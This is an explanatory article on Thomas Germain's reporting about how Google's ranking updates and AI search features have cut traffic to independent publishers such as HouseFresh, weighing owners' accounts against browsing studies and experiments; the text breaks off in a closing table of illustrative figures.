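# Thomas Germain's reporting on Google's AI search and independent publishers

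## Germain's work and how websites came to depend on Google

Thomas Germain is a BBC technology journalist who reports on how Google's search engine affects the websites that depend on it for readers. Many of these sites, such as the air-purifier review site HouseFresh, are independent publishers, run by their owners or a small company rather than a large media group. They are part of the open web, where anyone can publish or read websites without going through one company's service.

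Germain first covered the subject at Gizmodo, a US technology news site. He was still its senior technology reporter in February 2024, when he appeared on *Thomas Germain, Gizmodo* (2024), an episode of the podcast Coffee with Journalist. He is now a senior technology journalist at the BBC and writes the weekly Keeping Tabs, according to Podcasting Today's *BBC Studios launches tech podcast The Interface for global audiences*. He also hosts The Interface with Karen Hao and Nicky Woolf. RadioToday announced that the podcast would begin on 12 February 2026.

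Germain's main BBC articles on Google and the web are "Google just updated its algorithm. The Internet will never be the same" (May 2024), "Is Google about to destroy the web?" (June 2025) and "You might be ghosting the internet. Can it survive?" (July 2025). This account is based on his interviews, his Gizmodo reporting and other writers' descriptions of the BBC articles.

In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a US public-radio broadcast of 27 May 2026, Germain described Google as the gateway to the internet. He said a study, which he did not name, had found that roughly 80% of online activities begin with a Google search. He warned that such statistics are hard to get, so the figure is a rough guide at most.

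### How a search becomes income

According to its guide for site owners, Google first uses automated programs called crawlers to follow links from known pages to new ones and download the text, images and video there. It then analyses the copy and may store it in its index, a very large database. When several pages have similar content, Google picks one to represent the group.

When someone types a query, Google searches its index and ranks the matching pages. The ranking depends on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google doesn't accept payment to rank a page higher, and it doesn't promise to crawl, store or show any page.

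The searcher then sees the results and may click on one. A website's referral traffic is the visits it gets through links on another service, in this case Google. The click-through rate is the share of searches, or of times a link is shown, that lead to a click. A zero-click search is one that ends without a click on any result.

The site can earn money from the reader only after the click. It can show adverts, sell a subscription or its own product, or recommend somebody else's product and take a commission if the reader buys through its link. Germain told On Point that the web grew up on an "unspoken agreement" in which sites let Google copy their pages free and Google sent them people in return. Travel Lemming, an independent publisher with a stake in the dispute, quotes a 2020 post on Google's official blog that similarly referred to a "fundamental fair exchange". However, the unspoken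 agreement had no stated terms, and Google's guide does not commit the company to sending a site any minimum number of readers.

To see how clicks affect a site's income, suppose Google shows links to a small review site a million times a month, and the site earns an average of $50 per 1,000 visits from adverts, commissions and subscriptions combined.

| Invented monthly figures | Before | After the click-through rate halves |
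| --- | --- | --- |
| Times Google shows the site's links | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Click-through rate | 4% | 2% |
| Visits from Google | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Income at $50 per 1,000 visits | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Costs | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Surplus or loss | $500 surplus | $500 loss |

Income halves along with the click-through rate, but writers, hosting and products to test cost the same however few people read the reviews, so any profit falls by more than half. If a site got only half of its visits from Google, and all visits were worth the same, the same fall in click-through rate would reduce its income by a quarter. The review site could get back to $2,000 if Google showed its links twice as often, or if each remaining visit became worth twice as much. Any estimate of the harm to publishers therefore depends on how much people search and what a visit earns, as well as on how often people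 click.

### Ranking updates

A ranking update changes the rules Google uses to order search results, so a site can lose its place even if its content stays the same. Google announces broad changes, called core updates, several times a year, and makes smaller ones continually without notice.

Google compares a core update to revising a list of 20 favourite restaurants made in 2019. New restaurants have opened since, and the writer has come to like some older ones more, so others drop off the list without having become bad. The comparison describes ranking reasonably well but leaves out the difference in scale. A restaurant that one person stops recommending still has its other customers, while a website that falls in Google's rankings may have few other ways to reach new readers.

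Google's advice depends on how far a site falls. Google recommends no drastic action for a site that slips from second to fourth place, but a review of the whole site for one that falls from fourth to twenty-ninth. Improvements can affect the results within days, after several months, or only after the next core update. The review site in the example would lose $500 each month it waited.

In August 2022, Google released an update that introduced a signal applying to a whole website, which mattered especially to sites with many pages (Google, 2022). Google used a machine-learning model to assess how much of a site's content was unhelpful. If the amount was relatively high, everything on the site became less likely to rank well, including good pages. Google's warning signs included pages that mainly summarise other people's work and sites that cover many topics in the hope that some will do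 well in search. Google also told owners that removing unhelpful pages could help the rankings of the rest.

Interpreting advice like this is part of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher. A year after that update, one of the oldest technology news sites was deleting thousands of its old articles to try to rank higher in search results.

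### CNET's deleted articles

Germain broke the story in August 2023 in the Gizmodo article *CNET Deletes Thousands of Old Articles to Game Google Search*. Archived copies of CNET's author pages showed that the company had removed small batches of articles until mid-July, then thousands over the following weeks. A CNET representative confirmed the deletions but would not say how many articles were removed. The company also shared an internal memo explaining the deletions.

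In that memo, CNET (2023) called the practice "content pruning", which meant removing, redirecting or refreshing pages that no longer helped readers. Its example was a 1996 article about the internet provider AOL's service tiers. CNET wanted to spare readers outdated information and to signal to Google that it was "fresh, relevant and worthy of being placed higher than our competitors".

When choosing which pages to delete, CNET's staff considered each article's age, length, traffic and historical significance, as well as how often Google crawled it, Gizmodo reported. CNET kept a copy of each deleted story, sent another to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and promised current staff at least ten days' warning. Taylor Canada, its senior director of marketing and communications, said that in an ideal world everything would stay online, but that "we are penalized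 by the modern internet" for leaving it there.

Google denied that any such penalty existed. After Germain asked for comment, Danny Sullivan, its public liaison for Search, posted a series of tweets. He wrote "That's not a thing!" about the belief that Google dislikes old content. MediaPost's *Google Warns Against 'Content Pruning' As CNET Deletes Pages To Improve SEO* reports his reply to a later question about old pages with broken links that nobody could make useful again. Sullivan said such a page probably would not rank well itself. He said removing it might help Google crawl the rest of a massive site but would not improve Google's assessment of the site as a whole.

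The SEO specialists Germain interviewed partly disagreed with Google. Chris Rodgers, who runs the SEO agency CSP, told Gizmodo that pruning can work but takes a lot of expertise, and that a publisher should first try to update an outdated page or redirect its visitors to a better one. Lily Ray, then head of organic research at the marketing agency Amsive Digital, said "this isn't always true" of Google's claim that deletion alone brings no benefit. Both advise companies on search for a living, which gives them experience of many sites but also a reason to believe that such work is effective. The commentator Nick Heer sided with Google in Pixel Envy's *CNet Deletes Thousands of Old Articles*. He could not see why an old article about AOL would hurt a site whose decades of coverage should count as a sign of authority.

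Some of this quarrel comes from treating old pages and unhelpful pages as the same thing. Sullivan was denying that age counts against a page, while CNET's memo was about pages that had stopped being useful. On such pages, Google's written advice was closer to CNET's view than Sullivan's tweets suggest. Google had said in 2022 that removing unhelpful content could improve the rankings of a site's other pages. In its guidance on core updates, Google calls deletion a last resort but adds that removing sections made mainly for search engines can help the good content that remains. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that Google's John Mueller found CNET's plans "pretty reasonable & nuanced" and thought they were unlikely to have a noticeable effect on its rankings.

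Germain's story is good evidence of what a large publisher believed and did, but it doesn't show that the deletions helped, because it gives no figures for CNET's rankings before and after. The word "game" in the headline is a little harsher on CNET than the memo warrants, since the company also gave its readers' convenience as a reason.

Germain pointed out that the deletions removed part of the public record and that hundreds of journalists could lose access to their published work. A former CNET writer told Gizmodo anonymously that the deletions would hurt people who had been laid off by CNET's owner, Red Ventures, and needed their articles to apply for jobs.

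Even CNET, which had a corporate owner and teams to analyse its traffic, could not be sure what Google wanted. Germain wrote that the SEO practices behind many newsrooms' strategies are partly trial and error, because Google reveals little about how it ranks sites. He acknowledged that Google may have an honest reason for this secrecy, since publishers who prune badly can cause problems for themselves and for Google, but noted that it also leaves the company freer to rank sites as it likes.

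### Three changes to the results page

Ranking updates move a link up or down the list of search results. Since 2024, Google has also been changing what appears around that list, so a site can keep its rank and still lose clicks.

The first change was AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google had offered them to volunteers from May 2023 and tested them on some ordinary users from March 2024, according to Search Engine Land. On 14 May 2024 Google began releasing them to everyone in the United States. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, announced the release in *Generative AI in Search* (2024) and expected the summaries to reach more than a billion people by the end of that year. She also wrote that a link inside an AI Overview gets more clicks than the same page would have got as an ordinary listing, but she gave no figures. Even if she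 is right, the claim applies only to pages that an AI Overview links to, not to the other pages in the results.

AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, followed in 2025. It answers in prose instead of the usual list of links. Google announced it on 5 March (PPC Land, 2025) as an experiment open at first to paying subscribers. *AI in Search* (Reid, 2025) announced on 20 May that it was available to everyone in the United States. AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once and combines the results into one answer with some links. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* recommended it for questions that might once have taken several searches. This saves the searcher time, but each of those searches used to give publishers a separate chance of a click.

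Google introduced the AI search box on 19 May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the box expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to word them, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. On the same day, Google let users ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue directly into AI Mode, which by then had more than a billion monthly users. The box looks much like the old one, and Michigan Public (2026) considered the merging of AI with traditional search behind it the bigger shift.

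Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of On Point, overstated the change when she opened her programme a week later by saying that Google was killing the link. Google had promised that people would still get a range of results, and when Chakrabarti tried AI Mode on air, she found a small link icon in the text and a column of links to the right. Her Google page still had the old search box that morning, which Germain put down to a slow rollout. Germain made the narrower complaint that Google now makes links small, buries them and puts them beside an answer that leaves readers little reason to click.

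## What site owners say happened to them

Several owners of independent sites have publicly described how they lost most of their visits from Google. Their accounts give dates and details, but only for the owners who came forward. The fullest account is a series of four posts from February 2024 to July 2025, ending with HouseFresh's *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*.

### How HouseFresh works

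Managing editor Gisele Navarro runs HouseFresh from the UK with her husband, Danny Ashton, who founded it. They began publishing properly in 2021, she said in The Unscripted SEO Interview Podcast's *Gisele Navarro on Rebuilding HouseFresh After Google* (2026). The site takes no advertising or sponsorship and buys the products it reviews. When it can't buy an American model from Britain, it donates the price to a charity the manufacturer picks.

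HouseFresh times how long an air purifier takes to clear smoke from a test room and measures its noise and power use. The $360 Molekule Air Mini+ took three times as long as models at a third of the price. HouseFresh advised readers against it, although the site earns a 3% commission on purchases made through its links, which would be $10.80 for the Molekule and about $3.60 for a cheaper rival.

### From 4,000 visits a day to 200

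HouseFresh's traffic from Google started to fall in September 2023. Search Engine Journal reported that between 14 and 28 September, Google rolled out a new version of the system it had introduced a year earlier to find unhelpful sites. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the aim was to weed out pages that are written to rank in search and don't help or inform anyone.

Navarro and Ashton thought Google was rewarding such pages. In February 2024 they went through its top ten results for "best air purifier for pets", a search they had given up on. Better Homes & Gardens came first, followed by Real Simple. Dotdash Meredith published both magazines, and their pages named the same expert and used the same photographer. Better Homes & Gardens claimed to have tested 67 purifiers but had published no individual reviews or test data. BuzzFeed listed 22 purifiers and justified its choices mostly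 with Amazon customer reviews. Navarro and Ashton showed only that readers couldn't check Dotdash Meredith's testing, and they conceded that the company might have paid a laboratory for real tests.

Owen (2024), writing for the journalism publication Nieman Lab, ran her own search and found HouseFresh at number 60, far below the magazines. But she recalled that Google's top result for "best air purifier reviews" had been Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-review site. HouseFresh's owners admire Wirecutter, so a big brand in first place isn't always a mistake.

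Google began its next core update on 5 March 2024. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), it promised to show less content that "feels like it was made to attract clicks" and more that people find useful. It was changing several ranking systems at once and warned of more fluctuation than usual for up to a month. Google said owners who already made satisfying content didn't need to do anything new.

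HouseFresh's traffic fell sharply on 9 March. Navarro reported in May that the update had cut the site's search traffic by 91%. HouseFresh had ranked second for "best budget air purifiers" since May 2023, but its article now appeared below adverts, a 2016 answer from the question-and-answer site Quora, lists from large media brands and 64 Google Shopping listings.

Navarro also wrote that daily visits from Google had dropped from 4,000 in October 2023 to 200, and that most of those 200 visitors had searched for the site by name. *'Google is broken'*, an AFP article in The Star, gave the same figures and reported that she had cut her staff drastically. AFP probably got the figures from Navarro, so they don't independently confirm her account.

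A fall from 4,000 to 200 visits a day is a 95% drop, not 91%. The figures are consistent if the 91% covers only the March update. HouseFresh would then have had about 2,200 visits a day just before the update, having already lost nearly half its traffic over the autumn and winter.

Google told AFP that it launches only changes that its experiments have shown will "meaningfully improve results for people". It defended the rise of Quora and the discussion site Reddit by saying that people often want to learn from others' experiences. These claims are about searchers in general. They don't contradict Navarro's account, because an update could improve most searches and still push a good air-purifier site far down the results.

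Google also announced a rule against "site reputation abuse" with the March update, to take effect on 5 May. The rule targets sites that host other companies' pages, with little oversight, to exploit the host site's search rankings. This addressed part of HouseFresh's complaint, but Navarro pointed out that publishers could still do the same with in-house staff.

### Recovery, then AI Overviews

Navarro told The Unscripted SEO Interview Podcast that HouseFresh began to reappear in Google's results in August 2024 and improved again in March 2025. She partly credited Google's enforcement of the new rule and thought a day she and other owners had spent with Google's engineers might also have helped. That meeting took place in October 2024, so it can't explain the first improvement.

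Navarro then said that Google was showing links to HouseFresh far more often and the site's positions were holding, but clicks kept falling. *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, described earlier internal analytics from Navarro that suggested more people were seeing HouseFresh's content in AI Overviews and fewer were clicking. Her remark about positions deserves less weight than the traffic figures, because she said in the same interview that she no longer checks where the site ranks, as she didn't think she could watch it fall to nothing twice.

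Navarro added that an AI answer may name HouseFresh and show its video but link the product's name to a Google shopping panel instead of the site's review. HouseFresh then earns no commission, even if the buyer chose the product because of the site's test.

In 2025 HouseFresh spent weeks testing what AI Overviews told shoppers about air purifiers, including models HouseFresh had invented. The answers were positive even about the invented models. HouseFresh traced 43.1% of the facts to manufacturers, with 19.4% coming from their own websites and 23.7% from shop listings that used their data. It judged 19.5% of the linked pages irrelevant, mostly in answers about the invented models. Asking for a product's drawbacks often still produced sales language. Asking for "a good reason not to buy" a model worked better, although some of the faults listed were false.

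These tests cover one kind of product in mid-2025, and HouseFresh competes with AI Overviews for the same readers. They are evidence about the quality of the answers but don't measure how many visits the site lost because of them.

### Other sites and their dates

The film and television site Ready Steady Cut (2024) lost half its traffic on 28 September 2023, the day Google finished that month's update. Its owner said the site had been making $400,000 to $500,000 a year and that it let all of its roughly 20 writers go. It spent $20,360 on audits and technical repairs but saw no improvement in twelve months. He also said the BBC had interviewed the site in May 2024, the month of Germain's article on the update, but he didn't name the reporter.

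Brandon Saltalamacchia, who owns the handheld-gaming site Retro Dodo, dates his losses to the same update. CNET's *Google Search Changes Are Killing Websites in an Age of AI Spam* reported that traffic to his and many other small sites dried up after it. AI Overviews are unlikely to explain the two sites' losses in September 2023, because Google was then showing its AI summaries only to volunteers.

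The cause of Morgan McBride's losses is less clear. She runs Charleston Crafted, a home-improvement site, and in March 2024 she posed for a Google advert about how the company had helped her business. By the time the advert ran about a month later, her traffic from Google had fallen by more than 70%, according to Bloomberg. Her income from display adverts fell by 65% over the following year. McBride suspected that AI answers were responsible, but Google was then only testing AI Overviews on some users, and its core update was under way. The update is the more likely cause of the initial fall in traffic, though AI Overviews may have helped to prevent a recovery.

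The travel blog The Planet D got 90% of its traffic from Google. Its owners, Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil, told Bloomberg that traffic halved in the first few months after AI Overviews arrived. After traffic had fallen 90% and revenue almost as much, they stopped updating the blog and turned to YouTube, which Google also owns. NPR also tied the closure to AI Overviews in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*. The timing fits, but the core update had rolled out in March and April, only weeks before AI Overviews. Neither report gives the blog's search rankings, so it's unclear how much of the loss each change caused.

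Nicolas Bouliane, who has run the guide All About Berlin since 2017, blames the layout of the search results page for his loss, which he puts at 75%. In *AI is killing All About Berlin*, he wrote that searchers used to get a link to his site but now get a page of adverts and an AI answer first. The Ringer (2026) quoted his warning that at this pace the site "will not survive into 2027".

### Telling a lower rank from an AI answer

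An owner who sees only total visits can't tell whether Google has moved the site's link down the list or put an AI answer above it. Google's free tool for site owners, Search Console, also records impressions (how often Google showed the site's links), click-through rate and average position. These figures should move in different ways:

| Cause | Average position | Impressions | Click-through rate |
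| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google ranks the page lower | Worse | Usually lower | Lower |
| An AI answer appears above an unchanged link | Same | Same or higher | Lower |
| Fewer people search for the topic | Same | Lower | Same |

The comparison works best for one search phrase at a time, in the same country and on the same type of device, before and after the fall. A site-wide average can hide a collapse on the few pages that earn most of the site's money.

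A steady average position also doesn't prove that a site has kept its rank. Taylor (2026), in *Google’s 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers*, warned that Search Console counts every link in an AI Overview as position one. Suppose a page ranks eighth for a phrase, and Google then starts linking to it in an AI Overview on half of the searches. Its average position improves from 8 to 4.5, although the ordinary link hasn't moved. Even if the ordinary link dropped to fourteenth, the average would be 7.5, slightly better than the original 8.

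For a long time owners could hardly separate the two kinds of link, because Google included the AI figures in its overall search totals, according to PPC Land. On 3 June 2026 Google announced a separate report in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). At first the report was available for only a subset of sites and showed impressions but not clicks. Google added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, according to Southern's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026). That was more than two years after The Planet D's traffic began to fall.

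Wilson-Beales (2026) pointed out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that even the new reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. They count the people who clicked on a link in an AI answer, but they don't show how many would have clicked on an ordinary link if the answer had not been there.

An owner could better identify the cause of a traffic loss by keeping a dated log of where the site's ordinary link ranked for each important search phrase and whether an AI Overview appeared above it. If click-through rates fell only for phrases with an AI Overview, while the ordinary rank stayed the same for every phrase, the AI answer would be the best explanation. None of the owners here has published such a log. For the falls of 2023 and early 2024, the best available evidence is their timing, which suggests that changes in ranking caused them.

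### How far the cases can be trusted

The losses are hard to doubt. The owners give dates, several of which match Google's updates, and they laid off staff or abandoned sites that had supported them for years. Google disputes the owners' explanation. It told Bloomberg that it was "misleading to make generalisations about the causes" of falling traffic from individual examples, because seasons, readers' interests and routine updates also affect traffic.

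Google was more sympathetic in private. Owners told Bloomberg that at the October 2024 meeting, Google representatives apologised to about 20 of them and called their sites the kind of helpful content Google wanted to show. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief search scientist, would not promise that any site would recover. The apology is better evidence of the sites' quality than the owners' own opinion, but it doesn't establish how high any of them should rank for a particular search.

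The agency that Ready Steady Cut hired to audit its site found faults the owner hadn't seen: formulaic headlines, empty author pages and a "where to watch" tool that mostly sent readers back to Google. The owner fixed them, but the site didn't recover. The faults may therefore not have caused its fall, though they make it harder to judge how high the site deserved to rank.

Search Engine Land (2024) took a harder line, arguing that Google owes nobody traffic and that a business which relies almost entirely on it should examine its own decisions. Navarro accepts that Google owes HouseFresh nothing, but she argues that independent sites need some way to reach readers without paying a platform for access.

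Such stories can't establish how common the losses are, however many there are. Google said the owners at its meeting weren't representative, which is a fair objection, although Google chose the guests. When one page drops in the rankings, another takes its place, but an owner who has gained readers has less reason to call a reporter or write a long post about Google. Navarro did write about her gains, saying that the August 2024 update had helped HouseFresh and some other independent publishers while removing countless others from Google's results.

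## What traffic measurements show and how Google answers them

To measure how AI Overviews affect clicks in general, researchers need to observe searches that people make for their own reasons. Germain reported for the BBC on the best-known study of this kind, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

### Pew's browsing study

Pew, a US polling organisation, studied 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that tracks their browsing. It collected the address of every page they visited in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. In April a scraping service repeated the searches for Pew, and about 18% of them produced an AI Overview.

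| What people did after a search | With an AI Overview | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the AI Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a link of either kind on 9% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one, a relative difference of about 40%. The figures for ended sessions are less reliable because Pew counted a session as over once someone left the browser for five seconds.

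The two groups of searches weren't alike, though. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced an AI Overview, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% that began with a question word. Someone who types "Facebook" wants to reach a website and will probably click, while someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may read it on the results page and leave, as people could before AI Overviews existed.

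This difference could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose people click on a result in 15% of 800 keyword searches and 5% of 200 questions, and AI Overviews don't affect whether they click. If Google shows an AI Overview for a tenth of the keyword searches and half of the questions, the click rate will be about 9% on pages with an AI Overview and 14% on pages without one.

Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later checked for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using the same data and adjusting for each search's length and wording and for how often each person tended to click. The gap remained, although it was narrower for longer searches. However, wording is only a rough guide to what someone wants. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and "How do I choose an air purifier?" are both questions, but only the first has a one-line answer. The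 researchers didn't claim that AI Overviews caused the difference.

Repeating the searches weeks later was another weakness, since the original searcher may have seen a different page. If these errors were random, they would have put some searches in the wrong group and made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

### Google's objection and Pew's reply

In Germain's paraphrase, quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*, Google told the BBC to disregard the evidence as bad research, biased data and meaningless anecdotes. Google also said that web traffic fluctuates for many reasons and that AI Overviews link to a wider variety of sites. It told MediaPost that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set" that didn't represent search traffic.

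Pew didn't choose the searches, so any skew would have to come from its panel or from how it processed the data. People who let a polling organisation track their browsing may well differ from other Google users, but the statement didn't describe the skew.

Aaron Smith of Pew told Germain that the findings were "broadly consistent with independent studies conducted by web analytics firms". Many of those studies also compared different kinds of search or different periods, so this is weaker support than it sounds. For example, PPC Land reported that the marketing agency Seer Interactive found a 61% fall in click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews between June 2024 and September 2025. But Seer also found a 41% fall over a year on searches without AI Overviews, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and something other than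 an AI Overview on the page must explain that fall.

Germain wrote that dozens of reports had found traffic losses of 30% to 70%, depending on the search. Pixel Envy's Nick Heer doubted that both figures could be valid. Both could be if they cover different searches, but a percentage fall can also make a small change look dramatic. The 70% figure, for example, came from a drop in click-through rate from 2.94% to 0.84%. The same research found that the rate nearly doubled for pages the AI Overview linked to.

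Heer accepted that AI Overviews were reducing traffic overall and thought Google should provide evidence if it disagreed. He also objected to Germain's joke citing an answer from Google's own chatbot, Gemini, that AI Overviews hurt websites, because such answers only repeat news articles on the subject. Germain cited Gemini again on *On Point* in 2026, this time as part of his argument that the facts were clear. Heer's objection is right, and Germain's case is stronger without Gemini's answer.

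### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode.

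More than 95% of people in the first two groups didn't notice a change or weren't sure there had been one. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview to someone who couldn't see it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without an Overview, which Pew couldn't do.

On those searches, people averaged 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the AI Overview and 0.62 when they didn't, according to PPC Land's account of the June revision. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%, slightly above the 38% in their April draft. People clicked no outside site on 73% of searches with AI Overviews and 54% of searches without them. On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

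The 40% loss applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 41% of all searches. The others averaged about 0.63 clicks in the group that saw Google's normal page. Across all searches, AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks to outside websites by about 16%. Sites that mostly answer questions would lose more than that, and sites that people search for by name would lose less. The experiment found a clear effect on searches for information. It found no effect distinguishable from zero on searches for a particular site or a purchase, but it included fewer of those.

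Removing the AI Overview raised clicks only when it was at the top of the page, as it usually was. In those searches, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search in the April draft. Google chose the positions, however, so the searches with a lower AI Overview may have been of a different kind.

People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for the normal page. But many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension, so this figure is only suggestive.

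The experiment doesn't cover phones, and its participants were paid volunteers who browsed a lot. Two weeks may also be too short for people to change how often they search. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than Pew's study that AI Overviews cause people to click less. The two studies found reductions of nearly the same size.

### From clicks to a website's traffic

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Wikipedia's records to look for the effect of AI Overviews. Google released the feature in May 2024 in the United States, which provides about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The paper compares visits from search engines to roughly 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and does the same with French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

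Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month, relative to the other languages. An earlier estimate of about 15% still circulates, for example in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

The 5% is an average that includes many readers who never saw an AI Overview. If only American readers had been affected, their visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The real figure is probably lower, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during the period. Wikipedia is also unusual because it's famous and AI Overviews often link to it. A small guide or review site may lose a larger share of its visits, but this study can't show how much larger.

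Publishers' own records cover more ordinary sites but don't separate the different causes of a decline. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Two of those three years came before AI Overviews launched.

*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) presented a study for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, covering eight large British publishing groups and 10.8 billion page views over six months. Visits from Google fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves warned that at this rate the publishers would lose half their page views from Google by the third quarter of 2027.

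That forecast assumes traffic falls 7.1% every quarter for ten quarters, which would leave 48% of the original level. One quarter's change is a poor basis for this because news and the seasons also affect how much people read, and comparing winter with spring can't separate these effects from that of AI Overviews. By the time Reeves published the forecast in July 2026, four more quarters had passed, and their figures would have been a better test than the projection.

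### Small sites and chatbots

The loss may also depend on a site's size. PPC Land reported figures from Chartbeat, which measures publishers' audiences, showing that search traffic fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. The figures came out in March 2026, so the period probably includes Google's core update of March 2024, which hit HouseFresh before AI Overviews were widely available. The figures are therefore good evidence that small publishers did worse, but not that AI Overviews were the reason.

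A study of AI chatbot users found an even sharper contrast. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht used browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to follow 2,041 Americans who had started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard. For about five months they searched as much as before, then their use of search engines fell 21.7%.

Chatbot users' total browsing barely changed, but they spent less of it on small sites. The researchers ranked websites by size and divided them into four groups with equal traffic. The last group contained about 4.5 million sites, most of them small, and chatbot users' traffic to those sites fell 41.8%. Their traffic to the top 500 sites did not fall significantly.

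The 41.8% figure covers only people who had started using chatbots, and few had by then, so it doesn't measure how much small sites lost overall. Nor does it measure the damage done by AI Overviews, which Google hadn't yet released to the public. The study does point to a second reason for small sites to lose readers after 2023, which is that people who put a question to ChatGPT never see Google's results.

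Some sites have lost little search traffic. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* reports that ordinary Google results supplied 46.4% of US government websites' traffic in one calendar year and 44.1% in the next. People often need a government site for tasks an AI Overview can't do for them, such as filling in a form.

### Germain's 60%

Germain told On Point that zero-click searches, where people get an answer and leave, had "grown to something like 60%" since Google added AI to its search engine. The Next Web's *Google's AI search overhaul is great for Google* gave the same figure after Google's announcements that month.

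Zero-click searches already made up about 60% of searches when AI Overviews arrived. SparkToro's *2024 Zero-Click Search Study* used browsing records from January to May 2024 and put the share at 58.5% in the United States and 59.7% in the European Union. Google didn't release AI Overviews in the United States until mid-May, and the European Union didn't have them yet.

Germain's description doesn't quite fit the figure either. In SparkToro's study, about 37% of searches ended the session, and about 22% led to another search. People who searched again hadn't left Google, and many may not have found their answer. Some of those who did leave may have given up.

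SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) gives a newer and higher figure for the American share, 68% for January to April 2026. SparkToro benefits from interest in the subject because it sells audience research and its co-founder has a book on zero-click marketing, but it explains its methods and warns that the panels differ.

| Period | Zero-click share of US searches | Source of the browsing data |
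| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | About 45% | Jumpshot |
| 2019 | 49% | Jumpshot |
| January to May 2024 | 58.5%, later restated as 60.45% | Datos |
| January to April 2026 | 68% | Similarweb |
| March 2026, desktop only | 22.4% | Datos |

Taken at face value, the share rose about 15 percentage points in the eight years before AI Overviews and 7.5 points in the two years after. The yearly increase roughly doubled, as one would expect if AI Overviews had added to an older trend. But some of the 7.5-point rise could come from switching panels, and almost all of it (7.2 points) came from people searching again rather than ending their session.

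Datos's figure of 22.4% is much lower because of differences in definitions, panels and devices, according to PPC Land. In SparkToro's 2024 study, almost half of mobile searches ended the session, more than twice the share on desktop. A desktop-only count that left out repeat searches would therefore come close to 22.4%.

PPC Land also reported a Similarweb estimate that the share of zero-click searches had risen from 56% before AI Overviews to nearly 69%. Both figures come from Similarweb, but PPC Land didn't make clear whether they covered all searches or only news searches.

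Most Google searches end without a click, as Germain reported, and his figure of 60% was probably too low by 2026. But he wrongly implied that AI had raised the share to that level.

### What Google says about total clicks

Google mainly defends itself by citing total clicks, which can hold steady while clicks per search fall. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total clicks from ordinary results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She said people were searching more and seeing more links on each page. She accepted that some sites were losing traffic while others gained, and said people increasingly wanted content such as forums, videos and podcasts.

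Google's claim that its traffic to websites is "relatively stable" is plausible. SparkToro found in 2024 that a shrinking share of Google searches led to outside websites, but total traffic to them was fairly stable because the number of searches was growing. Still, the claim is more modest than the one Google made in an earlier post, that its search engine sent more traffic to the open web every year.

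A stable total could still hide heavy losses at small sites. Suppose searches rise by a quarter while clicks per search fall by a fifth:

| Invented monthly figures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Clicks per search | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total clicks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clicks to big forums and video sites | 600,000 | 680,000 |
| Clicks to large publishers | 300,000 | 270,000 |
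| Clicks to 1,000 small sites combined | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Clicks to the average small site | 100 | 50 |

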